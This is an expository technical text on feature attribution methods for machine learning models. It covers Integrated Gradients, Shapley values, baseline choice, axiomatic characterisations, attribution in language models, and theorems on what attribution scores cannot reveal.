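The Shapley values for the example were 4 and 2. They differ from the Integrated Gradients scores because Shapley's routes from the baseline to the input change one feature at a time, while Integrated Gradients follows a straight line, changing all the features together. Every such route gives scores with the right total, so completeness doesn't determine which to use, and Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line with a further axiom about symmetry. The choice can change the scores substantially.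 For a model that returns the smaller of x1 and x2, with a zero baseline and the input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0) and the Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2). Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers seems "somewhat subjective".

The straight line also draws practical objections. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that it introduces fine texture and noise at the same rate as the main shapes in an image. Networks can react erratically to fine detail, which produces gradients that leave speckles on the map. Their alternative route introduces the dominant patterns first. They report cleaner maps, but acknowledge that their mathematical argument for the route does not show that the scores are more faithful to the model.

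### Choosing a baseline

Suppose the training data for the example model average (0.5, 1). With that average as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives about 2.17 to x1 and 2.33 to x2, so x2 now ranks above x1. The total is 4.5 because the model returns 1.5 at the baseline.

The formula multiplies by the difference from the baseline, so with a black baseline every black pixel in an image scores exactly zero. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, the map for a photograph of a killer whale leaves out the black parts of the animal. A baseline of any other single colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour. The article also gives a medical example. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, but with a baseline of zero it would receive no attribution for a prediction of high risk.

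Using a blurred copy of the photograph as the baseline avoids the problem of ignoring pixels of one colour. But blurring hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours, so this baseline tends to give higher attributions to edges and textures than to smooth areas.

Another method, called expected gradients, computes the scores against many baselines, such as images drawn from the training data, and averages them. Black pixels can then receive credit, because few of the baselines are black in the same place. Using the average training image as a single baseline is not equivalent, because the average of thousands of varied photographs is close to uniform grey, and grey pixels would score close to zero.

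The choice of baseline can also change the signs of the scores. In an experiment on artificial data with two features, *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) found that a baseline inside the range of the data gave only positive scores, while one outside it gave both positive and negative scores. The paper recommends a baseline within the data and on the boundary between two classes.

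I don't expect any rule of this kind to hold everywhere, and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) gives some reason for doubt.

In tests of a variant of Integrated Gradients with twelve baselines, the effects of the baselines differed from one image model to the next. Changing the baseline from the average colour to random noise reduced the overlap between the map and the object from 0.12 to 0.09 for EVA-02, but raised it from 0.156 to 0.166 for ResNet101.

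### Other corrections to the gradient

Gradients can differ sharply between two almost identical images, which produces speckle. SmoothGrad reduces this by adding random noise to many copies of the input and averaging their gradients. In the two-feature example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives scores of (6.25, 4) on average. These scores are still rates of change and do not add up to the output. SmoothGrad also does not solve the problem of flat regions, unless the noise is large enough to reach the part of the function that slopes.

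DeepLIFT was an earlier method for handling flatness. It runs the network on the input and a reference input, and records how much each neuron's activation differs between the two. It then works backwards from the output, replacing each neuron's gradient with the change in the neuron's output divided by the change in its input. In the flattened model this ratio is 1/2, and multiplying it by the feature's change of 2 gives the correct score of 1.

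DeepLIFT needs far fewer calculations than Integrated Gradients, but it can give different scores for two networks that return the same output for every input through different internal steps. Sundararajan and colleagues construct such a pair. At the input (3, 1), with a zero reference, DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for one network and (2, −1) for the other, while Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both.

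Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards. It starts with the output score and divides each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, roughly in proportion to their contributions. Like DeepLIFT, it aims to assign relevance where the plain gradient would be zero, and its results depend on the network's internal steps. However, Sarpong and Commey note that a common version of LRP reduces to gradient times input in some simple networks.

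Grad-CAM produces a less detailed but more coherent map, highlighting a region, such as a dog's head, instead of scattered pixels. It uses an internal layer of an image network, in which each channel is a coarse grid of values that respond to some visual pattern. For each channel, it averages the gradient of the class score over the grid and multiplies the grid by that average. It then adds the weighted grids together to form the map.

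A tidier map is not necessarily more accurate. Taimeskhanov and Garreau cite randomisation tests in which some image methods produced maps that did not depend on the model.

### Pixels and tokens

Each pixel in a colour image has three values, for red, green and blue, and a gradient method scores them separately. Software usually adds the three scores to get one per pixel. Some maps then show only the absolute value, and losing the sign can matter in medicine. When Sundararajan and colleagues explained a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the edges of lesions received positive scores and their interiors negative ones. A map of absolute values would have shown both as important without showing this difference.

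Text needs more preparation because words cannot be changed by small amounts. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers called an embedding. The method takes gradients with respect to the embedding and combines the results into one score per token. Adding the scores for all the numbers in an embedding keeps the sign and leaves the total across tokens unchanged. Taking the length of the gradient vector instead measures only how sensitive the output is to that token.

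*Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) scores whole passages. It adds up the absolute Integrated Gradients scores of a passage's tokens and divides the sum by the square root of the passage's length, so that long passages do not automatically get the highest scores.

The baseline is harder to choose for text than for images because a vector of zeros does not correspond to any token. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the zero vector by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that models that generate text one token at a time never learn to treat zeros or padding as missing information. The model in that paper learns by filling in masked tokens, so its mask token is a natural baseline, but most chatbots have no equivalent token.

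This may be one reason why Integrated Gradients often does poorly on language models. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, compared it with gradient times input on six models and two datasets. They removed the highest-scoring tokens and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. Integrated Gradients, with 20 steps, was clearly worse in six of the twelve comparisons, practically level in five and better in one, so it is not a safe default here even though it needs more computation. In a word-prediction test on Llama 3.2 3B, removing the top tokens lowered the log-probability by an average of 0.69 for Integrated Gradients and 1.12 for gradient times input.

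In some language models, the scores also fail to add up to the change in output, as the method guarantees they should. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and that selection can switch abruptly along the line from baseline to input. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured the gap between the total and the actual change for one such model. The median gap was 56 per cent with 20 steps, 121 per cent with 50 and 47 per cent with 200. Keeping the selection fixed along the line reduced the 200-step gap to 17 per cent. Even with the large gaps, removing tokens in order of their scores affected the output more than removing them at random in 91 per cent of cases, so the ranking can still be useful when the total is wrong.

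### When the output is a long text

At each step, a language model assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary. To explain why it wrote a particular token, an analyst must choose whether to explain the token's raw score (its logit), its probability or the logarithm of its probability. The choice can change the explanation, because a word in the prompt can raise the logits of all the candidates equally and leave their probabilities unchanged. Nguyen computed Integrated Gradients for answers to 120 questions and found that the rankings of prompt tokens for the logit and the log-probability had a correlation of only 0.57.

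Liu and colleagues suggest explaining the whole set of next-token probabilities when several continuations would be acceptable, as in translation. They also score each token by its effect on the model's confidence. One of these two approaches beat the older gradient methods in most of the paper's removal tests, even though the tests measured the probability of one specific token.

Attribution is also difficult when a model generates text, because the words it has already written become part of its input. Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The French words already written help to predict "noir", so they get high scores. Someone who wants to know which English word accounts for "noir" needs to keep the French words in the input but exclude them from the attribution, and the answer is then "black".

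In Nguyen's experiment, the model's own earlier tokens received 29 per cent of the total attribution and the user's question 25 per cent. Much of the rest went to formatting tokens. Excluding the model's own tokens changed the ranking of the prompt tokens, and only about half of the top five stayed the same. Attributions that include the model's own tokens can mislead developers, most clearly when a model invents a fact in a summary. If most of the attribution falls on the summary's own preceding words, a developer may conclude that the source document played no part, although the calculation did not test this.

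*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer and attributes the sum to the prompt. This gives one score per prompt token, but it combines the reasons for the answer's content with the reasons for its grammar and phrasing. It also misses influence that passes through the generated text. For example, if a model works out a subtotal from the prompt and then uses it in the final answer, the prompt's direct effect on the final answer may be small.

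Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace how a prompt influences an answer indirectly, through the text generated before it. They score each generated token or sentence against everything before it, set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest to add up to 1. They then multiply the scores along each chain from the answer back to the prompt, and add up the results for each part of the prompt. Suppose a final answer's scores are 0.2 for prompt sentence A and 0.8 for a subtotal, and the subtotal's scores are 0.1 for A and 0.9 for prompt sentence B. Direct attribution gives B a score of 0, while including the chains through the subtotal gives B 0.72 and A 0.28.

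They tested the method on arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant sentences and measured how evenly the scores covered the relevant ones. The method improved on direct attribution in 17 of 20 comparisons across five scoring methods and four models. The gains were small or absent with Integrated Gradients. Coverage rose from 0.55 to 0.64 on one Llama model and fell from 0.16 to 0.15 on a larger one. Discarding negative scores keeps the calculation stable but removes from the explanation any sentence that pushed the model away from its answer.

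Diffusion language models refine a whole text over many steps instead of writing from left to right, so they have no next token to explain. An analyst can instead ask which words in the prompt led to the final text, or at which step the model settled on it. To help answer these questions, *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) extends Integrated Gradients to individual steps and layers. The paper presents the results as a first check on a hypothesis, one that takes little compute and complements experiments that intervene in the model directly.

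## Axioms and what they settle

For the example model f(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + x1·x2² at the input (1, 2), with a zero baseline, the Shapley values are (4, 2), Integrated Gradients gives about (3.33, 2.67) and gradient times input gives (6, 8). There is no known correct answer to check these against. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of a test that would show whether an odd result came from the attribution method, the model or the altered inputs. They turned instead to axioms, properties that any reasonable attribution should have, which would settle the choice if only one method satisfied them all.

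### Six axioms

Write x for the input, b for the baseline and φi(f) for the score of feature i under the model f.

- Completeness: the scores add up to the change in output, Σ φi(f) = f(x) − f(b). This matters most when people use the output as a number, for example to set an insurance premium.
- Dummy: if changing xi never changes the output of f, then φi(f) = 0.
- Symmetry: if swapping xi and xj never changes the output of f, and xi = xj and bi = bj, then φi(f) = φj(f).
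- Linearity: φi(αf + βg) = α·φi(f) + β·φi(g). If a bank averages two models, the attributions for the average are the averages of the attributions.
- Sensitivity: if x and b differ only in feature i, and f(x) ≠ f(b), then φi(f) ≠ 0.
- Implementation invariance: if f and g return the same output for every input, then φi(f) = φi(g) for every feature. Training can reach the same function through different internal settings, and the explanation should not depend on which one it happened to reach.

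| Method | Completeness | Dummy | Symmetry | Linearity | Sensitivity | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one feature at a time | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plain gradient | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gradient times input | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| DeepLIFT | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| LIME | No | Varies | Varies | Varies | Varies | Yes |
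| Integrated Gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley, single baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley, conditional | Yes, against the average output | No | No | Yes | Not applicable | Yes |

The entries for LIME vary because its penalty can set a coefficient to zero and its random sampling can give two equivalent features different scores. LRP is not in the table because its properties depend on the propagation rules the analyst picks.

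In a larger table, Sarpong and Commey list DeepLIFT as satisfying the dummy and symmetry axioms, but the two equivalent networks from the previous section show that it can break both. Suppose a third network runs the two and subtracts the second output from the first. It always returns zero, so neither feature matters, but DeepLIFT's scores at (3, 1) are (1.5, −0.5) minus (2, −1), or (−0.5, 0.5), which breaks the dummy axiom. Rescaling the first feature so that both inputs equal 1 also breaks symmetry, because the two scores still differ.

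Conditional Shapley values break the dummy axiom because they give credit to features the model does not use when those features correlate with ones it does use. They can break symmetry even when the features are independent. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, consider the model x1 + x2, where each feature is either 1 or 2. If x1 is 2 in 10 per cent of cases and x2 is 2 in 50 per cent, then at (2, 2) x1 scores 0.9 and x2 scores 0.5, because 2 is rarer for x1.

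They also report a failure of linearity, but it arises because they change the list of features between models. In their example, they explain the models y² and x using only the feature each contains, and explain the sum of the two models using both features. The feature y then scores 22.5 for y², 0 for x and 13.25 for the sum. With both features in every calculation, y scores 11.25 for y² and 2 for x, which add up to its score of 13.25 for the sum.

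### Shapley's theorem

Shapley's 1953 theorem concerns the value function v, not the model. Exactly one rule for dividing v(all) − v(none) among the features satisfies completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity, all defined in terms of v. A feature is a dummy if adding it to a set never changes v. Two features are symmetric if, for every set that contains neither, adding one changes v by the same amount as adding the other.

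The usual proof, which appears in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024), splits v into simple pieces called unanimity games. The unanimity game for a set of features returns 1 when all of them are known and 0 otherwise. If v(none) = 0, there is exactly one way to write v as a weighted sum of these games. In the running example, v(1) = 2, v(2) = 0 and v(both) = 6, so v is 2 times the game for x1 alone plus 4 times the game for the pair.

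In the game for x1 alone, x2 is a dummy, so completeness gives x1 the whole 2. In the game for the pair, the two features are symmetric, so each gets 2 of the 4. Linearity then requires adding these shares, which gives 4 for x1 and 2 for x2. The same steps work for any number of features and always lead to a single possible attribution.

In *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) prove that when a model has several outputs, the four axioms require a separate attribution for each one. Any rule that mixes the outputs must break one of the axioms. For example, they trained a network to predict age, sex and a metabolic risk score from 75 measurements. A doctor who wanted a single explanation that takes account of how those three outputs relate would have to give up an axiom to get it.

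The theorem does not determine which value function v to use. Sundararajan and Najmi list seven approaches to explaining single predictions that build on or extend Shapley's idea, and these can give very different scores. They conclude that this variety makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". That criticism is fair if someone cites the theorem as a reason to prefer one value function over another. For a given v, however, it is still true that only one division satisfies the axioms.

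A bad choice of v can give scores to features the model does not use. In one example, a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on data from 442 patients, used only three of its ten features, yet conditional Shapley values gave scores to the other seven. The calculation averaged the model's output over patients who shared the known values. If no other patient shares any of a person's values, knowing one feature identifies that person, so v reaches f(x) as soon as the first feature is known. Every feature then gets the same score, whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this. Practical versions avoid it by also counting patients with similar values, but the axioms do not help decide how similar those values must be.

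The scale of the output is another open choice. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) finds that attributions for a probability, its log-odds and the final yes-or-no decision can differ in sign and in which feature is most important. Suppose a model has one feature, and three reference applicants have log-odds of −10, 2 and 2, which correspond to probabilities of about 0, 0.88 and 0.88. A new applicant has log-odds of 0, or a probability of 0.5. Her log-odds are above the reference average of −2, but her probability is below the reference average of 0.59, so her feature scores +2 on the log-odds scale and −0.09 on the probability scale.

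Sundararajan and Najmi also found a mistake in the uniqueness theorem that Lundberg and Lee published with SHAP. The theorem replaces Shapley's axioms with three properties: completeness; "missingness", which gives absent features a score of zero; and "consistency", which means that a feature's score must not fall if its contribution to every set grows or stays the same. Lundberg and Lee claimed that these properties made symmetry unnecessary.

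The counterexample is the model x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of essentially zero. Adding the features in one fixed order and crediting each with the resulting change in the model's output gives attributions of (0, 0, 1). This rule has all three properties, but its attributions differ from the Shapley values, which are 1/3 each. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) repairs the theorem by adding a restricted form of symmetry. The scores that SHAP computes stay the same, because the correction affects only the argument for them.

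### The uniqueness of Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for Integrated Gradients in two steps. They first claimed that only path methods, which add up gradients along a route from the baseline to the input, satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance. They then claimed that the straight line is the only single path that also satisfies symmetry. They acknowledged that averages over several paths, including the Shapley value, satisfy all the axioms too.

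Both steps had gaps. The first relied on a theorem from economics about sharing a project's cost among its users. In that setting, extra demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that these restrictions don't apply to neural networks, and that without them routes that double back also satisfy the axioms.

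For example, take the model x1·x2 with a zero baseline and the input (1, 1). A route could raise x1 to 1, raise x2 to 1, lower x1 to 0, lower x2 to 0, and then raise x1 and x2 again in turn. This route gives x1 a score of −1 and x2 a score of 2. The scores add up to 1, as they should, but x1's is negative even though raising x1 never lowers the output. Averaging routes that only raise the inputs could not produce a negative score here.

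Lundstrom and colleagues close the gap by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no feature get a negative score if the output never falls on the way from the baseline to the input. For smooth models, the methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, dummy and linearity are exactly those that average attributions over forward-moving paths. This class still includes Integrated Gradients and the single-baseline Shapley value.

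The second step fails because symmetry only restricts features whose values and baselines match. In the running example the values are 1 and 2, so the axiom does not apply. Another method could use a path on which, at time t, each feature has covered a fraction t^c of the distance c from its baseline to its value. Features with equal values and baselines still move together, so all six axioms hold. In the example, x1 moves as t and x2 as 2t², and the scores are (2.8, 3.2). This method ranks x2 first, while Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value, which satisfy the same six axioms, rank x1 first.

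Changing the units of measurement does not change the scores this path gives. Sundararajan and Najmi make this an axiom, affine scale invariance, which requires the same scores whether a temperature is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. To single out Integrated Gradients, they add proportionality, which requires scores proportional to the features' values when the model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero. For (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1), Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, a ratio of five to one, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46.

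They single out the Shapley value with a different axiom, which requires that raising a feature not lower its score if the model's output never falls as that feature rises. Their proofs also borrow from the cost-sharing literature, and Lundstrom and colleagues found the same gap in those proofs and closed it with the same extra axiom.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) later gave four sets of axioms, each of which singles out Integrated Gradients within a stated class of methods. Sarpong and Commey think that deriving the same method from several sets of axioms strengthens the case for it. The four results show that Integrated Gradients is a natural choice within those classes, but a user who cares more about the Shapley value's properties than about proportionality has no mathematical reason to switch to it.

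### Are these the right axioms?

Critics attack linearity more than any other axiom. Kumar and colleagues focus on its simplest case, additivity, which covers the sum of two games. They quote a game theory textbook that calls additivity "mathematically convenient" but harder to justify than the other axioms, because adding two games has no obvious meaning. Without additivity, a method could give unused features zero and divide the total equally among the rest. For the linear model 100·x1 + x2 at (1, 1), that rule gives each feature 50.5, so Kumar and colleagues accept that additivity is needed for sensible answers on additive models.

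They complain that it does not help with models that multiply features together. Suppose f = x1·x2, the features are independent with means of 0, and the input is (10, 0.1). The output is 1 and each feature's Shapley value is 0.5. Yet raising x1 by 1 adds only 0.1 to the output, while raising x2 by 1 adds 10. The equal scores are useless to someone who wants to know which change would have the larger effect. They do make sense if the question is how the output changes when one feature is set to its mean, because setting either one to its mean would take the output from 1 to 0.

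Sundararajan and Najmi defend linearity by arguing that any attribution forces a model into a linear form, so the attribution should at least preserve whatever linear structure the model already has. Linearity is also useful in practice because it lets TreeSHAP score the trees in a model one at a time.

Kumar and colleagues describe a proposal by Frye and co-workers to drop symmetry instead and count only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If x1 causes x2 in the running example, x1 must join first and the scores become (2, 4). Kumar and colleagues object that the result depends on how much the analyst knows about the causes.

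Kumar and colleagues also draw on research into how people explain things to each other, which finds that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another. Shapley values based on averages explain why the output is f(x) rather than the average output, but the average may not be what anyone expected. If a model gives half of all applicants a 10 per cent chance of repaying and the other half 90 per cent, the average is 50 per cent, although no applicant has that predicted chance.

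People are also selective about causes. In an example that Kumar and colleagues take from this research, a beetle grows long wings if it is warm and has at least one of two mutations, and this beetle has both. People would cite the temperature, since neither mutation was necessary. If the baseline is the absence of all three, the Shapley values are 2/3 for temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. Temperature ranks first, as people would expect, but the mutations also receive credit, although most people would leave them out.

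Choosing the baseline deliberately answers part of this criticism. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that, for a rejected loan applicant, the bank could use a baseline that matches her on everything she cannot change. Her age would then score zero, and the attribution would cover only features she could act on. This makes the comparison explicit, though the bank still has to choose it and the applicant has to understand it. Sarpong and Commey defend axioms more broadly, arguing that they let people choose between stated properties instead of arguing over which explanation is correct. The corrected theorems support this claim, which is more modest than uniqueness.

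### Building attributions from simple models

Taimeskhanov and Garreau object that the axioms determine too much. If a model depends on only one feature, completeness and dummy give that feature a score of f(x) − f(b) and every other feature zero. Adding linearity fixes the scores for every GAM, since a GAM is a sum of such models. For other smooth models, the attribution must equal the gradient at some chosen point times the change from the baseline, plus the attribution of the linear approximation's remainder. They prove an upper bound on that last term that grows with the model's curvature and the number of features. They worry that every method satisfying these axioms inherits the known weaknesses of gradient times input.

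The result requires methods to agree when a model is nearly linear, which is where most people would want them to. For the curved example model, methods that satisfy all six axioms still gave different attributions: (4, 2), (3.33, 2.67) and (2.8, 3.2).

The limit also assumes that models with nearly equal outputs get nearly equal scores, which is not true of Integrated Gradients. Adding 0.001·sin(10,000·(x1 − x2)) to a model changes its output by at most 0.001. At the input (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the added term changes the Integrated Gradients scores for x1 and x2 by +10 and −10.

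Their alternative keeps linearity and a continuity condition, and starts from models simple enough to explain by hand. With two features scaled to run from 0 to 1, the simplest model returns 1 if both features fall within given ranges and 0 otherwise. If x1 is inside its range, it scores the width of the range for x2, and the other way round. The reasoning is that when almost any value of x2 will do, the condition on x1 matters more. Any continuous model is approximately a weighted sum of many such boxes, so linearity gives its scores. As the boxes shrink, the score for x1 approaches

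φ1 = ∫₀¹ f(x1, y) dy

This is the model's average output when x1 is fixed and the other feature varies evenly over its range. Statisticians already plot this quantity, called partial dependence, to show how a model's output changes with a feature.

For the model f = x1, the formula gives x1 a score equal to its value but gives the unused x2 a score of 1/2, the average output. An auditor checking whether a model uses a sensitive feature could easily mistake such a score for evidence that it does. Other starting scores for the boxes lead to other methods, including some existing ones. Somebody therefore still has to make a choice, but the choice is now between starting scores rather than axioms, which may make it easier to see.

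### When one number per feature is enough

Whichever axioms a method satisfies, a list of d scores has no separate entry for interactions between features. The Shapley values (4, 2) in the running example are also the correct attribution for the model 4·x1 + x2 at the same input, which has no interaction. A reader who sees only the scores cannot tell which model produced them, even though the example model would return 0 if x1 fell to 0 and the other model would return 2.

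Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, use this limit to connect SHAP with GAMs. They split a model's output into effects of single features, of pairs, of triples and so on. A feature's Shapley value is its own effect plus an equal share of every joint effect it takes part in:

φi = Σ (effect of S) / |S|, summed over all sets S that contain i

If there are no joint effects, nothing has to be divided among the features, and the scores describe the model fully. Enouen and Liu use the conditional value function, so the joint effects in their analysis also include redundancy, where correlated features carry the same information.

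InstaSHAP combines KernelSHAP's regression, which explains one input at a time, with a generalised additive model (GAM), which covers the whole dataset. It trains the GAM on inputs with randomly hidden features, using KernelSHAP's weights and including each feature's curve only when that feature is visible. The heights of the trained curves then estimate the Shapley values without a separate calculation for each prediction.

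The connection also suggests a check. Before relying on SHAP, an analyst can train an ordinary GAM on the same data. If the GAM matches the original model's accuracy or reproduces its predictions, Enouen and Liu consider SHAP generally trustworthy for that dataset. If it falls well short, the original model probably relies on interactions that the scores don't show separately. Enouen and Liu tried this check on three tasks.

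| Task | Neural network | GAM | GAM with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly bike demand (error, lower is better) | 6.6% | 17.4% | 6.2% |
| Tree species (accuracy) | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Bird species in photographs (accuracy) | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |

Plain GAMs performed worse than the network on all three tasks. For bike demand, this is mainly because the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day. For tree species, altitude and soil type overlap, because some soils occur only at certain altitudes. In both cases, a GAM with a few interactions performed slightly better than the network. For the bird photographs, even a GAM that could combine neighbouring patches of the image performed far worse than the network.

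A failed check is a useful warning, though it can also mean that the analyst trained the GAM badly. A pass gives less assurance, because two equally accurate models can rely on different features. Checking whether the GAM reproduces the original model's predictions is therefore a better test than comparing accuracy. Correlated features can also make a pass misleading. The model f = x1 is itself a GAM, so it passes, but if x2 duplicates x1, conditional Shapley values give half the credit to x2. An analyst whose GAM passes may also no longer need SHAP, because people can read the GAM directly.

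## Proofs of what attributions cannot tell a user

People usually use an attribution to answer a question about the model, such as whether a higher income would have raised an applicant's estimate. The sign of a score can give the wrong answer, as the model 4x − x² showed earlier. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for SHAP, Integrated Gradients and similar methods, no way of reading the scores is reliable unless the user already knows something more about the model. This result also covers more careful readings, such as trusting only large scores or comparing a feature's score with the others.

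### Guessing the model's behaviour from its scores

The proofs treat the user's task as a statistical test. The user knows the input, the baseline distribution and the scores, but not the model's formula, and has to choose between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the input. In one version, the user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. This matters to a rejected applicant who is looking for a way to change the decision, a problem researchers call recourse. In the other, the user wants to know whether the output depends on the feature at all. A developer might ask this about a feature that the model should ignore.

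A reading rule turns the scores into a guess about whether the output rises or falls, and the guess may involve chance. The rule's true positive rate is the probability that it guesses "rises" when the output rises, and its true negative rate is the probability that it guesses "falls" when the output falls. Since the user doesn't know which model she has, each rate is taken on the model where the rule does worst. Any rule that ignores the scores has rates that add up to 1. For example, tossing a fair coin gives 0.5 and 0.5, and always guessing "rises" gives 1 and 0.

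The main theorem concerns methods that are complete and linear, in the sense of the previous section. For every such method and every reading rule,

true positive rate + true negative rate ≤ 1

so a user who studies the scores can do no better, in the worst case, than one who ignores them. The theorem makes two assumptions. The question must concern a neighbourhood of the input that leaves part of the baseline distribution outside it. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine either behaviour inside the neighbourhood with many different behaviours outside it. Piecewise linear functions with a few bends can do this, and so can ordinary neural networks.

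The proof relies on the fact that a complete score compares the output at the input with the output at the baseline, which may be far away. In a GAM, for instance, a feature's score is the height of its curve at the input minus the curve's average height over the baseline distribution. Changing the curve away from the input can therefore change the score without affecting the model's behaviour near the input. For example, raising the curve by 10 units over a region that holds 5 per cent of the baseline distribution lowers the score by 0.5. With suitable changes of this kind, a model that rises near the input and one that falls there can have exactly the same scores.

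The inequality follows once two such models exist. The reading rule receives identical scores for both, so it must output "rises" with the same probability, q, for each. It is then right about the rising model with probability q and the falling model with probability 1 − q. The worst-case rates can't exceed these respective probabilities, so they add up to at most 1.

An example with a single feature, based on one of their proofs, shows that an attribution can be negative even when a small increase in the feature would raise the output. Suppose the model is f(x) = 2x² − x and the input is x = 1, where the output is 1. The baseline is +√0.75 or −√0.75, about ±0.87, with equal probability. Over the baseline, the average of x² is 0.75 and the average of x is 0, so the average output is 1.5. Completeness requires the feature's attribution to equal the output minus this average, which is 1 − 1.5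 = −0.5. But the model's slope at x = 1 is 4x − 1 = +3, so a small increase in the feature raises the output by about three times as much.

The table adds two other models with the same input and baseline. The third model's output is 1 for x below −0.5, falls linearly to 0 at x = 0.5, and stays at 0 above that.

| Model | Output at x = 1 | Average baseline output | Attribution | Slope at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
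| 2x² − x | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | +3 |
| −x/2 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Flat, falling, flat | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

A user who sees a score of −0.5 cannot tell whether the output rises, falls or stays the same near the input. Trusting only large scores would not help, because multiplying the outputs of all three models by 100 changes each score to −50 and the slopes to +300, −50 and 0.

### How far the theorem reaches

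The result depends on how far the baseline is from the input. If the baseline in the example were always +0.87, the first model's score would be about +0.37, which has the right sign because the model's output rises throughout the interval from 0.87 to 1. The score of −0.5 comes from averaging in the distant baseline at −0.87, where the output is 2.37. A user who only cares about small changes can therefore learn more from a complete method by choosing a baseline close to the input, but the score then no longer explains why this case differs from an average one.

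A user can also learn more from a feature's score if she knows the form of the model. If the model is linear and the score uses a single baseline, she can recover the slope exactly by dividing the score by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline. If the model is a sum of curves, one for each feature, that each only rise or only fall, she can work out the direction of a feature's curve from the sign of its score and whether its value is above or below the baseline. The theorem applies to neural networks because they are not guaranteed to have either form.

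Plain gradients and LIME are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them. In the example the gradient is +3, which settles the question about small changes. But gradients are not a general solution, because the same model has a gradient of zero at x = 0.25. A user might conclude there that the feature doesn't matter, although raising it to 1 would increase the output by more than 1. The proof covers interventional SHAP but not conditional SHAP.

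The theorem, which Bilodeau and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in January 2024, shows that methods with both completeness and linearity can fail at a particular kind of task. The two properties are compatible, since SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both, but at least one later paper, *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), describes the theorem as a proof that they "cannot coexist". The theorem doesn't affect a user who wants to know how the output differs from the baseline output, which is the question that completeness addresses.

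According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients all give non-zero scores to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome but can help a model cancel out noise in other features. A non-zero score therefore does not show that a feature is associated with the outcome in the data.

The theorem describes the worst case, so it does not show how often an ordinary trained network misleads the user in this way. A reading rule could be right about most of the networks that people train and still have a worst-case total of 1. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once the user has defined the task, evaluating the model many times can outperform many more complicated attribution methods.

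### Asking the model directly

In the one-feature example, two evaluations are enough to show that the model's output rises from 0.72 at x = 0.9 to 1.32 at x = 1.1, even if a user might conclude otherwise from the attribution.

The bank would first have to specify its question about a rejected applicant, such as whether any increase in income of up to £10,000 would bring her estimated chance of repayment above the bank's threshold, with everything else in her application unchanged. It can then run the model at her current income and at every £500 step up to £10,000 above it, which takes 21 evaluations. The results answer the question directly, and neither the bank nor the applicant needs to understand Shapley values.

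A finite set of evaluations can miss changes in the model's output between the points tested, and how much it can miss depends on how quickly the output can change. Every income in the range is within £250 of one that the bank has tried. If the estimate never moves by more than 2 percentage points per £1,000, the estimate at any income is therefore within half a percentage point of the estimate at the nearest income tried. Without such a limit, the output could spike between the tested incomes, however closely they were spaced.

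The number of model evaluations becomes a serious problem when several features may change together. A grid with 21 values per feature needs 441 evaluations for two features and about 4 million for five. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse the number of queries needed as well as their accuracy, and this number depends heavily on what the user wants to establish. Random sampling needs far fewer evaluations if she only needs to find behaviour that is fairly common. If 10 per cent of nearby inputs would reverse the decision, 44 random draws have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them, however many features there are. If only one nearby input in a thousand would reverse it, she needs about 4,600 draws for the same chance. For comparison, KernelSHAP with 1,000 subsets and 100 reference inputs runs the model 100,000 times to explain a single prediction.

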